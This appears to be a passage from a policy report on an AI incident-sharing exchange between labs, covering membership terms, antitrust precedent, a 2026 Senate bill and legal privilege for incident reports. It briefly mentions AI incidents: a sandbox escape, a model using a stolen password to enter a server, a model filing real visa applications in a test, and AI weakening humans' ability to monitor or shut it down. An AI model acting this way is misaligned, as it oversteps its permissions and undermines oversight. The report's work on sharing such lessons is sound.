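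The second applicant publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It can't recall a flawed model once people have copied it, so a warning before release is especially valuable. It also can't see most of what goes wrong on other people's computers, so members may complain that it will report less than they do. The exchange could require it to report incidents from its own tests, give users an address for reporting other incidents, and pass those reports on. A court would probably uphold that condition, but probably not one that made the lab stop publishing its weights. Free models limit what other labs can charge, so a court might see the ban as an attack on a cheaper way of doing business, like the one in Michigan.

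A Chinese lab's models may have the same weaknesses as American ones, and a failure could harm people in any country where customers use them. However, the Chinese government might demand the exchange's records from the lab, and American export controls might forbid members to send it some of them. If the law bars a transfer, the exchange must obey. A ban that the members chose themselves would be harder to defend, at least if the lab competed for American customers, because it would be based on the lab's nationality and not on whether it could protect the records. It would be better to require every member to read sensitive records on the operator's system, without keeping copies, and to disclose any law that could force it to hand them over. American labs might also find the disclosure requirement awkward, because they can receive secret government demands too. Until the American government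 clarifies the export rules, as the Forum's director has asked, the Chinese lab might receive only warnings that are safe to publish.

The fourth applicant offers to report its incidents but refuses audits. Its records could be useful, and it may have good reasons for refusing, such as promises to keep customers' data private. But a duty to accept audits would probably hold up if challenged, because the exchange can't enforce reciprocity without some check. The limits on inspections proposed earlier would make the duty easier to defend, and the exchange could also let auditors read the files at the lab without taking copies. If the lab rejects every workable form of audit, the exchange can turn down its application and clearly explain why.

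The last case is a member caught withholding incident reports. Expelling it would protect the members that report honestly, but the exchange would lose its future reports. The operator should first establish whether the lab hid a serious incident or sincerely classified it as moderate. A mistake calls for a correction, while proven concealment could justify suspending the lab's access to the detailed records. That penalty would probably survive a challenge if the duty to report was clear beforehand and the exchange applied it equally. If members forgave the leading lab to keep its records but expelled a small lab for the same offence, the small lab could argue that withholding was only a pretext for expelling it.

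### Warnings for everyone, records for contributors

Shutting out a lab may also make the public less safe. The labs most likely to fail an admissions check may be the careless ones, which have the most to learn from other labs' mistakes. People harmed by a rejected lab's model won't care whether it had earned access to the warning. The exchange could therefore send its urgent warnings to non-members too, and offer three kinds of status:

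| Status | What the lab receives | What it must do | How its status can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered developer | Urgent warnings, with a test if it is safe to share | Obey the limits on use | Joins by meeting the published conditions |
| Member | Warnings, plus records as detailed as those it supplies | Report every incident above the threshold | Loses detailed records if proven to have withheld |
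| Suspended member | Urgent warnings | Keep reporting | Returns after filing the missing reports and passing an audit |

The Fifth Circuit offers some support for giving participants different kinds of status. It accepted that a listing service could reserve certain rights, such as a seat on its board, for brokers who bought a share. Its ruling relied on a 1912 case about railways that jointly controlled every route across the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court let those railways keep their joint company but made them admit other railways as owners on fair terms, and let railways that didn't want to become owners use the tracks on nearly equal terms. The National Association of Realtors' *NAR Policy Considerations* argues that rulings such as *Thompson* concern access to current listings and don't entitle non-members to every other service, though the association has an interest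 in reading them narrowly.

None of these cases tested a system in which access depends on how much data a firm contributes. The exchange would be in a stronger position if any lab could become a full member by meeting the same published conditions, and in a weaker one if low-priced competitors ended up permanently in the lower status.

Members may resent giving warnings to labs that contribute nothing, but the benefit to safety could be large. Suppose ten labs, six of them members, each have a 20% chance of a serious incident from the same flaw, and a warning cuts that to 5%. With no warning, the expected number of incidents is two. Warning only the members reduces it to 1.1, while warning all ten labs reduces it to 0.5. Members might report fewer flaws if outsiders also benefited, but warning everyone would still prevent more incidents than warning only members unless reports fell below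 60% of what members would have shared with a closed group.

The larger drawback is that suspension becomes a weaker threat. In the earlier game, the ordinary lab saved 3 by withholding and gained a net 2 a year from membership. If it can still get warnings worth 1 a year while suspended, it loses only about 1.95 from a three-year suspension at the same discount, so it would gain by withholding even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of catching it were 40%, a backstop would have to add a penalty of about 5.5 to make honesty worthwhile. The exchange could make suspension harsher by leaving useful details out of the free warnings, but labs outside the exchange would then be less able to fix the flaw.

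## Keep the exchange within antitrust law

An exchange that admits every qualified lab can still violate the Sherman Act if its members share the wrong information. The Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts have been deciding for a century when sharing information amounts to such an agreement. They have let competitors share lists of customers who don't pay their bills but have condemned them for sharing prices. Most of an incident record is closer to the list of bad customers, but a careless lab could easily include information closer to a price.

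### How shared facts can weaken competition

Imagine two labs that sell access to their models under private contracts with businesses. Each has a million users at $20 a month, and one is considering a discount to $18 that would win 300,000 users from the other. Ignoring costs, its revenue would rise from $20 million a month to $23.4 million until the rival found out and matched the discount. After that, each would earn $18 million a month. If the rival took six months to find out, the first lab would collect an extra $20.4 million. But if both labs reported their prices to a shared database every day, the rival would match the discount at once, so neither lab would have any reason to offer one, and they could keep prices high without an agreement.

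News about releases can have a similar effect. A lab that doesn't know what its rivals are about to launch has to keep improving its own product. If it reads in an incident record that a rival has stopped training its next model for two months, it can slow down or hold off on a price cut. Even an honest account of a sandbox escape can reveal such a pause, so somebody has to separate the safety lesson from the commercial news.

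### Lumber, flooring and cement

In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court held that an information-sharing plan among 365 hardwood producers was illegal, although nobody had signed an agreement to raise prices. The producers, who accounted for about a third of national output, reported every sale to a central office, which sent the price and the buyer's name to the whole group each week. They also shared their production, stocks and price lists. At regular meetings they discussed what they expected to produce, and the plan's manager warned them against producing too much. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that better information helped small, isolated mills compete intelligently.

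Four years later, the Court approved two other pools on the same day. The 22 companies in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925) made most of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates, and summaries of past sales and stocks. The summaries didn't reveal any one company's business, and the association published its figures in trade journals that most buyers read. The Court found no agreement on prices or output.

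In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court found nothing illegal in cement makers sharing facts about their customers. The makers let a builder reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price and pay only for what it took. A builder who needed 10,000 barrels for a bridge could reserve 10,000 from each of three makers and, if the market price rose, take all 30,000 and use the extra barrels elsewhere. The makers shared details of these contracts so that they could refuse to supply cement that the job didn't need. They also exchanged lists of customers who were late in paying, but each maker still decided for itself whether to give a customer credit.

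A warning about a malicious user is similar to the cement makers' lists. Each lab can learn that a company is copying models through distillation and then decide for itself whether to close that company's account. If the labs agreed not to serve the company, they would risk a group boycott claim.

### Boxes, plasterboard and salaries

Later cases showed that even an informal exchange of prices can be illegal. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes had about 90% of the trade in the south-eastern United States. They asked each other what they had last charged particular customers, and usually answered because they expected the same favour later. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the firms had no central office and no agreement to stick to the prices they quoted, new competitors were entering the market, and prices were drifting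 down. The Court reasoned that the exchange tended to hold prices steady because there were few large sellers, the boxes were much alike and customers bought mainly on price.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering. They said they needed the calls to comply with a law against price discrimination, which allowed a seller to lower its price for one customer to match a rival's offer. The Court refused to make an exception for the calls, so labs shouldn't assume that a legitimate reason for talking will excuse everything they discuss. But the Court also recognised that exchanging information can make markets more efficient. Courts should therefore consider the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged, and be most suspicious of exchanges of current prices.

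The Second Circuit appeals court set out those factors in more detail in *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil companies had held down pay by comparing what they paid professional and technical staff. The companies employed most of the people in these jobs across the industry. They allegedly exchanged current salaries and future pay budgets through surveys and met to discuss them. A lower court had dismissed the case, and the appeals judges revived it without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. They considered:

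- whether a few similar firms dominated the market;
- whether the data was current or historical;
- whether it identified particular firms or combined many of them;
- whether the public could see it;
- whether the firms held meetings about it.

An incident exchange looks risky on almost all of these points. A few labs dominate the market, and they would send one another private records of recent, individual events. The usual remedies are to delay the data, average it and publish it, but each would make the records less useful to an engineer trying to fix a flaw. The exchange's legal defense would have to rely mainly on the fact that its records describe technical failures, such as how a model found a password, which are almost no help to a rival in setting prices.

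### A Spanish register of borrowers

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar position on credit data in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006). A consumers' association had challenged a planned register that would let Spanish lenders check whether applicants had repaid earlier loans. The Court held that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't let lenders identify one another, and all lenders can use it on equal terms.

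The register would make it harder for some borrowers to get a loan. The judges said that even if the register restricted competition, it could still qualify for an exemption if it benefited consumers overall, and it didn't have to benefit every applicant. They left it to the Spanish courts to apply these principles.

An exchange between leading labs could meet the condition about equal access, but not the other two, because the market has few large firms and members would often work out which lab had sent a record. Failing those two conditions doesn't make the exchange illegal in Europe. The court was worried that lenders would learn about their rivals' market position or strategy, so the exchange would need to show that its records don't reveal either. Careless disclosure also creates legal risk for the lab that receives it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation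 between competitors, a firm that receives a rival's commercial plans may be presumed to have used them unless it objects. The operator should remove such material before any member sees it.

### The price field in the listings database

American estate agents got into serious antitrust trouble over a single field in their shared listings. Their listing services could lawfully pool addresses, photographs and asking prices, but a National Association of Realtors (NAR) rule also required the seller's broker to include an offer of commission to the buyer's broker. Buyers' agents could see the offer before deciding which homes to show.

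A buyer's agent would earn $12,000 on a $400,000 home offering 3%, but $4,000 on one offering 1%. A seller who offered the lower rate had reason to fear that agents would take their buyers elsewhere. Home sellers sued, arguing that the rule kept commissions high by making them pay the buyer's agent. In October 2023 a Missouri jury found that NAR and several large brokerages had conspired to inflate commissions, and awarded nearly $1.8 billion before the tripling that antitrust law allows.

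NAR settled in March 2024 for $418 million. From that August, listing services could no longer carry offers of commission, although they kept the rest of the database and brokers could still negotiate commissions elsewhere. The case shows that a small commercial addition can expose a useful data pool to a ruinous claim. It doesn't mean that every price in a database is illegal, because the sellers had challenged the requirement to offer a commission as well as the display of offers.

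An incident form could collect prices and launch dates unintentionally. Under "business impact", a lab might report the discount it gave an angry customer, and under "corrective action" it might reveal that it had moved a launch from March to June. The form should have no fields for this information, and the operator should check every free-text answer for it.

### Why safety isn't enough of a defence

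Labs probably can't defend a restriction on competition by arguing that it makes AI safer. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do less careful work and design dangerous buildings. The Court held that, under the rule of reason, judges consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and an industry can't defend the agreement by arguing that competition is itself undesirable.

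The labs should therefore be able to justify an exchange on competitive grounds. Sharing how a safeguard failed can spare several labs the expense of finding the same flaw, help small labs catch up and give customers more reliable products. Safety counts toward this justification when it makes the product better. The labs would have a much weaker case if they agreed to stop competing on a feature because the race to build it was dangerous.

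This affects the compulsory fixes inspired by the nuclear industry's safety body. If all the labs agreed not to release agents with internet access until they had installed the same filter, they would be restricting their own output. It would be safer to require each lab to run the operator's test, report the result and explain how it will deal with any failure. The lab would then choose its own fix and release date. A lab that did nothing could still lose its standing in the exchange if the independent operator applied a published technical standard and the other labs had no say in the decision.

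### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

Until recently, two sets of federal guidelines helped firms judge these risks. In 2023 the Justice Department and then the FTC withdrew their statements on antitrust in health care, which firms in other industries had also used. The statements included a safety zone for surveys of prices and costs, provided a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of the figure.

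Six labs of equal size could have met the last two conditions, since each would supply about 17% of the data, but not if one lab supplied two-thirds of it. Incident records never needed this safety zone because they don't contain prices or costs. Its conditions are still a sensible minimum standard for an occasional survey of what labs spend on safety.

In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agencies thought the guidelines had fallen behind developments such as algorithmic pricing. They also worried that companies were treating parts of the guidelines as safe harbours (conditions that protect a company from legal action) without a sound basis in law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, objected to withdrawing the guidelines in the last weeks of an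 administration, and another commissioner said businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance. The FTC invited comments on information sharing, among other subjects, and asked whether new technologies called for different rules. The agencies had not yet released a draft, according to the law firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May.

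They were still working on the update on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should include. Experts were still calling for guidance on AI in mid-November. A lab's lawyers therefore apparently have to rely on court rulings and narrower documents the agencies have left in place.

### What a letter from the Justice Department can do

In one of those documents, a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the agencies explained that companies are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by exchanging technical details of cyber threats, such as malware signatures. Such details differ from prices, costs and business plans, and sharing them helps companies protect their systems. Neither withdrawal covered this statement, though it relied partly on the 2000 guidelines. The statement would clearly apply to jailbreaks and stolen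 passwords, but less clearly to a model that misbehaved without any attacker.

The labs could ask about the rest through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In a 2000 letter, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it didn't intend to challenge its proposed programme for energy companies to share information about security weaknesses. The companies had agreed to limit the exchange to security and not to use it to recommend for or against particular suppliers.

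A favourable letter would not bind courts or stop customers from suing, and the department could change its mind if the facts changed. The letter would also cover only what the applicants describe, and a vague request for permission to "cooperate on safety" would probably get a vague answer. The labs should therefore send the complete rules, a sample record and a list of forbidden subjects, and ask separately about any duty to adopt fixes.

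The process can be slow. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) hoped for "prompt (!)" replies to such requests. An exchange could start with attacks and technical flaws, which the 2014 statement addresses most directly, and add the labs' own incidents after it receives an answer.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress went beyond guidance and wrote an antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Private companies don't violate federal antitrust law when they share signs of a cyber threat or ways to defend against one, or help one another prevent or investigate an attack, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts.

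Congress let the Act expire in September 2025, revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Sharing that took place while the Act was in force would keep its protection. Sharing after a lapse would not automatically be illegal, but companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust principles and the 2014 statement.

The Act suits some AI incidents better than others. If a model used a stolen password to enter another company's server, members could probably share the method as a cyber threat, even though no human attacker directed it. Anthropic's visa applications would be harder to classify that way, because the model used a public form. Distillation is also uncertain, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer agreement or terms of service, and a firm that copies a model may do little else.

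### The risks that the Schiff-Banks bill covers

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to fill some of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect companies that exchange information about six kinds of "covered artificial intelligence security risk":

- a hostile country, or a firm it controls, stealing, distilling or deploying AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
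- AI giving substantial help to someone developing or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security, public health or safety;
- AI substantially weakening the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down;
- AI improving itself, or helping other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
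- weak protection against unauthorised access, where such access would create one of these risks or benefit a hostile country.

The definition covers AI's "potential" to do these things, including during training and testing, so a lab could share a near miss from an internal test. This makes the bill more useful to an incident exchange than its sponsors' emphasis on Chinese espionage might suggest. A sandbox escape would probably come under the fourth category, but many other incidents would not fit any category.

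| Record | 2015 Act | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model uses a stolen password to enter a company's server | Probably covered | Probably covered if it evaded control |
| A Chinese firm copies a model through distillation | Uncertain | Covered if it seriously threatens national security |
| An American start-up does the same | Uncertain | Covered only if it creates another listed risk |
| A model in a test files real visa applications | Probably not | Uncertain |
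| A shopping agent repeatedly orders the wrong goods | No | Probably not |

These are predictions, since Congress hasn't passed the bill and no court has applied the 2015 Act to such cases. An exchange that wanted full protection would have to leave out some incidents or argue about each one. It would do better to design all its records to be lawful without an exemption and treat the bill as extra protection for records of the most serious incidents.

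### Purpose, controls and proof

The bill would protect sharing only if companies did it in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under that standard, other purposes could make up no more than an insubstantial part of the action. A two-hour meeting about a sandbox escape might still qualify if someone briefly mentioned an unrelated social event, but it would be foolish for the companies to risk mentioning a launch date.

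The requirement is less clear when the same change improves both safety and profit. A lab might read about a failed safeguard and fix its coding agent, making the agent easier to control and easier to sell. A rival's lawyer could argue that increasing sales was part of the purpose. A court would probably treat the increase as a side effect, but the lab would be in a stronger legal position if its security team had requested the record and documented the reason.

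Each lab that receives information must use it for a covered purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. A large lab could restrict the records to its safety and security staff, log who opens them and keep them away from its sales team. A start-up where the same engineer handles security and product design would find this harder. Keeping sensitive records on the operator's system, as proposed earlier, would help. A recipient that broke these rules would lose its own protection, but the bill doesn't remove protection from the lab that supplied the information.

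The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a lab that relied on it would also carry the burden of proof. The lab would have to show that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires, which could mean handing over emails and calling engineers as witnesses. The bill would therefore improve a lab's chance of winning a lawsuit without sparing it much of the cost. Good records of every disclosure would be worth having even with the exemption.

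The bill's protection for exchanging information wouldn't permit companies to fix prices, divide up markets, monopolise, boycott anyone, or exchange prices or costs. The association in *Maple Flooring* circulated average costs, so an AI exchange that did the same couldn't rely on the bill. Because the bill excludes boycotts, an exchange also couldn't use it to defend unfairly expelling a member.

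### Agreements to delay a model

A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, they would have to give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need permission or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. Companies that only exchanged information wouldn't have to give notice.

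The distinction matters because an agreement to delay directly limits what customers can buy. Yet the bill's list of forbidden conduct, such as price-fixing and boycotts, applies only to the clause on exchanging information. Companies that agreed to a delay would instead have to show that their exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they couldn't. A court could also stop either kind of cooperation if the Attorney General showed that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a delay by American labs would let a hostile country take the lead.

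An incident exchange doesn't need this power. It can tell every lab that a flaw exists, and each lab can decide for itself whether to delay its model. If the labs want to negotiate a joint delay, they should do so outside the exchange, with separate lawyers and records, so that a legal challenge to the delay doesn't shut down the exchange.

### What happened to the bill

The bill had supporters in both parties and both chambers. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's office named Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides as the leading House sponsors and listed Google and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. The office said the protection would cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum and other industry bodies.

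Senators also tried a faster route, securing a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But a draft bill gives companies no protection, and experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption. A lab should rely on one only after checking that the president has signed it into law and that its wording still covers incident records.

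### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development and strengthening safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*).

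They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

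The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea on the same day may simply share an opinion, and each company could slow down for its own reasons. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made a proposal, accepted it and confirmed it in public. As far as public reports show, no court had ruled on these claims by early December.

The case shows how a plaintiff might use an exchange as evidence, though it doesn't challenge incident sharing itself. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Stan reports that the complaint treats the request as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as a sign of intent. Labs that asked for a business review letter might face the same argument.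 But a careful request that set out the limits of the exchange would help them more in court than an unrecorded, informal conversation.

### Who wants an exemption

Supporters of the Schiff-Banks bill say uncertainty about antitrust law discourages labs from sharing urgent warnings. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says legal protection would take away the labs' "excuse for staying silent". Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass, also quoted there, accepts that sharing between rivals can endanger competition, but thinks the bill is written well enough to limit the danger.

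OpenAI's willingness to go ahead without an exemption suggests that antitrust law may not be an obstacle, although Altman welcomed federal safety rules. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, has also argued that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If OpenAI and Miller are right, labs can't cite antitrust law as a reason not to share ordinary incident records.

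FTC chair Ferguson doubts the labs' sincerity and has questioned why they want more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration has dismissed the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks until Washington leads.

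These critics mainly object to a coordinated slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked its experts about slowing or coordinating releases. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent judges from weighing safety against harm to competition. At least one favoured a formal exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

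Sharing incident records is much easier to defend than a slowdown, because each lab remains free to set its own prices and release dates. The labs don't need to wait for Congress to start the exchange, though a business review letter and a permanent version of the 2015 Act would help. If they asked for one exemption to cover both the exchange and a slowdown, they would weaken their case, because the strongest objections to the slowdown would then apply to the whole request.

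### Sorting a lab's information

Subject matter is the best guide to what the exchange can accept, but timing and detail also matter. For example, a lab reporting a flaw might write, "We paused training for six weeks, so the new model will launch in June." The operator could tell members that the lab interrupted a training run to fix the flaw, but leave out the length of the pause and the launch date. If the lab had already announced both, repeating them would add little risk.

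The operator should screen records before releasing them, and a lawyer who doesn't work for any of the labs should attend members' meetings. The labs should send safety and security staff to these meetings, not anyone who sets prices or plans products. If someone raises a forbidden subject, the lawyer should stop the conversation and record having done so. Agreeing to keep the discussion secret would make it look worse.

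No court has approved the following list, which applies the principles above to an exchange between a few leading labs.

| Risk | Information | Main concern | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Jailbreaks, attackers' methods and signs of an attack | Labs might agree on a joint response | Release promptly and let each lab decide how to respond |
| Low | A model's behaviour, the failed safeguard, the cause and a test | Details might reveal a future product | Release after removing commercial information |
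| Low | Past trends across all labs | One lab might dominate the figures | Publish only if readers can't work out one lab's figures |
| Medium | Incident rates for one lab or model | Rivals might use them to win customers | Limit access to safety staff and ban use in marketing |
| Medium | Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | Rivals might learn what is coming | Describe the danger without the model's name or timetable |
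| Medium | Training methods that may have caused a failure | Rivals might learn the lab's technical strategy | Keep the full method and send a specific warning |
| Medium | A supplier whose product failed | Labs might boycott the supplier | Describe the flaw and leave purchasing to each lab |
| Medium | Spending on safety or losses from incidents | Rivals might estimate the lab's costs | Release only old averages from at least five labs, none above 25% |
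| High | Prices, discounts and contract terms | Labs might stop undercutting one another | Reject |
| High | Launch dates, training schedules and plans to buy computing power | Labs might compete less hard | Delete unless already public |
| High | Salaries and hiring plans | Labs might hold down pay | Reject |
| High | Proposals to refuse a customer or delay models together | Labs might be making an illegal agreement | End the discussion and refer it to the labs' lawyers |

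## Protect reports from disclosure and connect them to government reporting

The operator can remove launch dates and prices from an incident report, but it has to keep the description of the failure. As Hoefer notes, a regulator or prosecutor might value a candid account as much as an engineer trying to prevent the next incident would. If the exchange gave a government agency a copy, a journalist might obtain it. A lab that expects officials or journalists to read its reports has a reason to write as little as possible.

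### How a report becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Labs can agree to keep incident records confidential, but a judge can still order them to hand the records over.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames this risk for companies' reluctance to share. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI, and had hoped that companies would contribute to a wider network of such records, but eight years later they mostly hadn't. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result. After that verdict, a lab's lawyers may well advise it not to record how its product hurt someone.

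McGregor suggests that a company's own lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to its liability. But this gives only limited protection. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers had a security firm investigate. A federal court later ordered the bank to give the firm's report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. A lab that shows its lawyers' analysis to competitors also risks losing any privilege over it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews from discovery.

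Openness about errors may be less risky than companies fear. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. A 2010 study found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. A lab whose model has harmed thousands of customers at once might also have to pay much more in compensation than a hospital would.

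Legal protection could still persuade a reluctant lab to share its records. The leading lab in the earlier game would share if the disadvantages were small enough, and protection from lawsuits would reduce them.

### Reports in the government's hands

The nuclear industry's safety institute, INPO, voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its reports on events at power stations, on condition that the agency wouldn't release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records. The NRC refused, relying on an exemption for confidential commercial information.

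Under a 1974 ruling, companies' information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The D.C. Circuit appeals court eased this test for voluntarily supplied information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It ruled seven to four that such information is confidential if the supplier wouldn't customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met the new test, so they stayed secret.

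The campaigners had objected that the NRC could have ordered the companies to hand over the reports, so an agency and an industry could hide information from the public by agreeing to call the submission voluntary. The majority replied that the Act doesn't oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

The stricter 1974 test still applied to information that companies had to supply, until the Supreme Court rejected it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, sought each store's food stamp sales, and a grocers' trade association fought to keep the figures private. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner no longer has to prove that release would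 cause substantial competitive harm. The Court did not decide whether information is protected without that promise.

A lab should therefore get a written assurance of privacy before it gives an agency an incident report, whether or not the law requires the report. It should also expect to lose protection for any details it has already published. Even with the assurance, the exemption only lets the agency refuse requests from the public. The agency can still read the report and act on it, and someone suing the lab can still demand the lab's own copy.

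### The privilege for hospitals

Congress gave hospitals much stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and other providers can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, which studies them and advises its clients. Each organisation must have contracts with more than one provider so that it can compare their experiences. The health department officially lists roughly 100 of these organisations.

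The privilege covers material that a hospital prepares for one of these organisations and sends to it, as well as the organisation's own analysis. People suing the hospital generally can't obtain this material or use it in court, and regulators generally can't use it in disciplinary cases. One of the few exceptions is for criminal cases, where a judge can examine the material privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

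The privilege doesn't cover a patient's medical record, bills or any other original record, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The patient's lawyer can get the chart that shows the dose and can question the nurse, but can't get the analysis in which the hospital worked out that two drugs had nearly identical labels.

Hospitals and patients have fought hardest over records that state law also requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who died after spine surgery in Kentucky wanted a report that a nurse had filed on the day of the operation. The state's supreme court held that the hospital couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold information that state regulations required it to record. Two years later, the same court limited that ruling in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. It held that a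 judge can search a hospital's privileged files for the required information only if the hospital hasn't met its state reporting duties.

The Florida Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). About four in five Florida voters had approved a constitutional right for patients to see records of harmful medical incidents, and the court held that the federal Act didn't override this right for records that state law required. In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, holding that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose. A hospital may therefore get different rulings from state and federal courts.

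An AI exchange could avoid much of this trouble by having labs write two documents. A lab would put the facts that a government requires in an ordinary report with no special protection, and its analysis of the cause in a separate record for the exchange. But until legislators create a similar privilege for labs, a court could order the release of both.

### What the privilege achieved

In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped to prevent further harm. Many of the hospitals that didn't take part thought it would duplicate their existing work. Legal protection therefore attracted a majority of hospitals, but far from all of them. The favourable ratings are the opinions of hospitals that had chosen the service, so they don't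 show how much harm it prevented.

Hospitals still miss or fail to record many of their mistakes. The inspector general reported in 2025 that hospitals hadn't captured half of the harm events that reviewers found in a sample of Medicare patients. A privilege can make staff less afraid to report, but it doesn't help them recognise an incident or give them time to write it up.

Lessons also spread slowly. Each organisation can advise its own clients, but the national database that combines their reports didn't publish its first figures until 2019, about ten years after the scheme began. An AI exchange with a single operator and a common form could share lessons much sooner.

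### What labs must tell governments

Some laws already require labs to report incidents. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026, along with two federal efforts that are not laws.

| Rule or process | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
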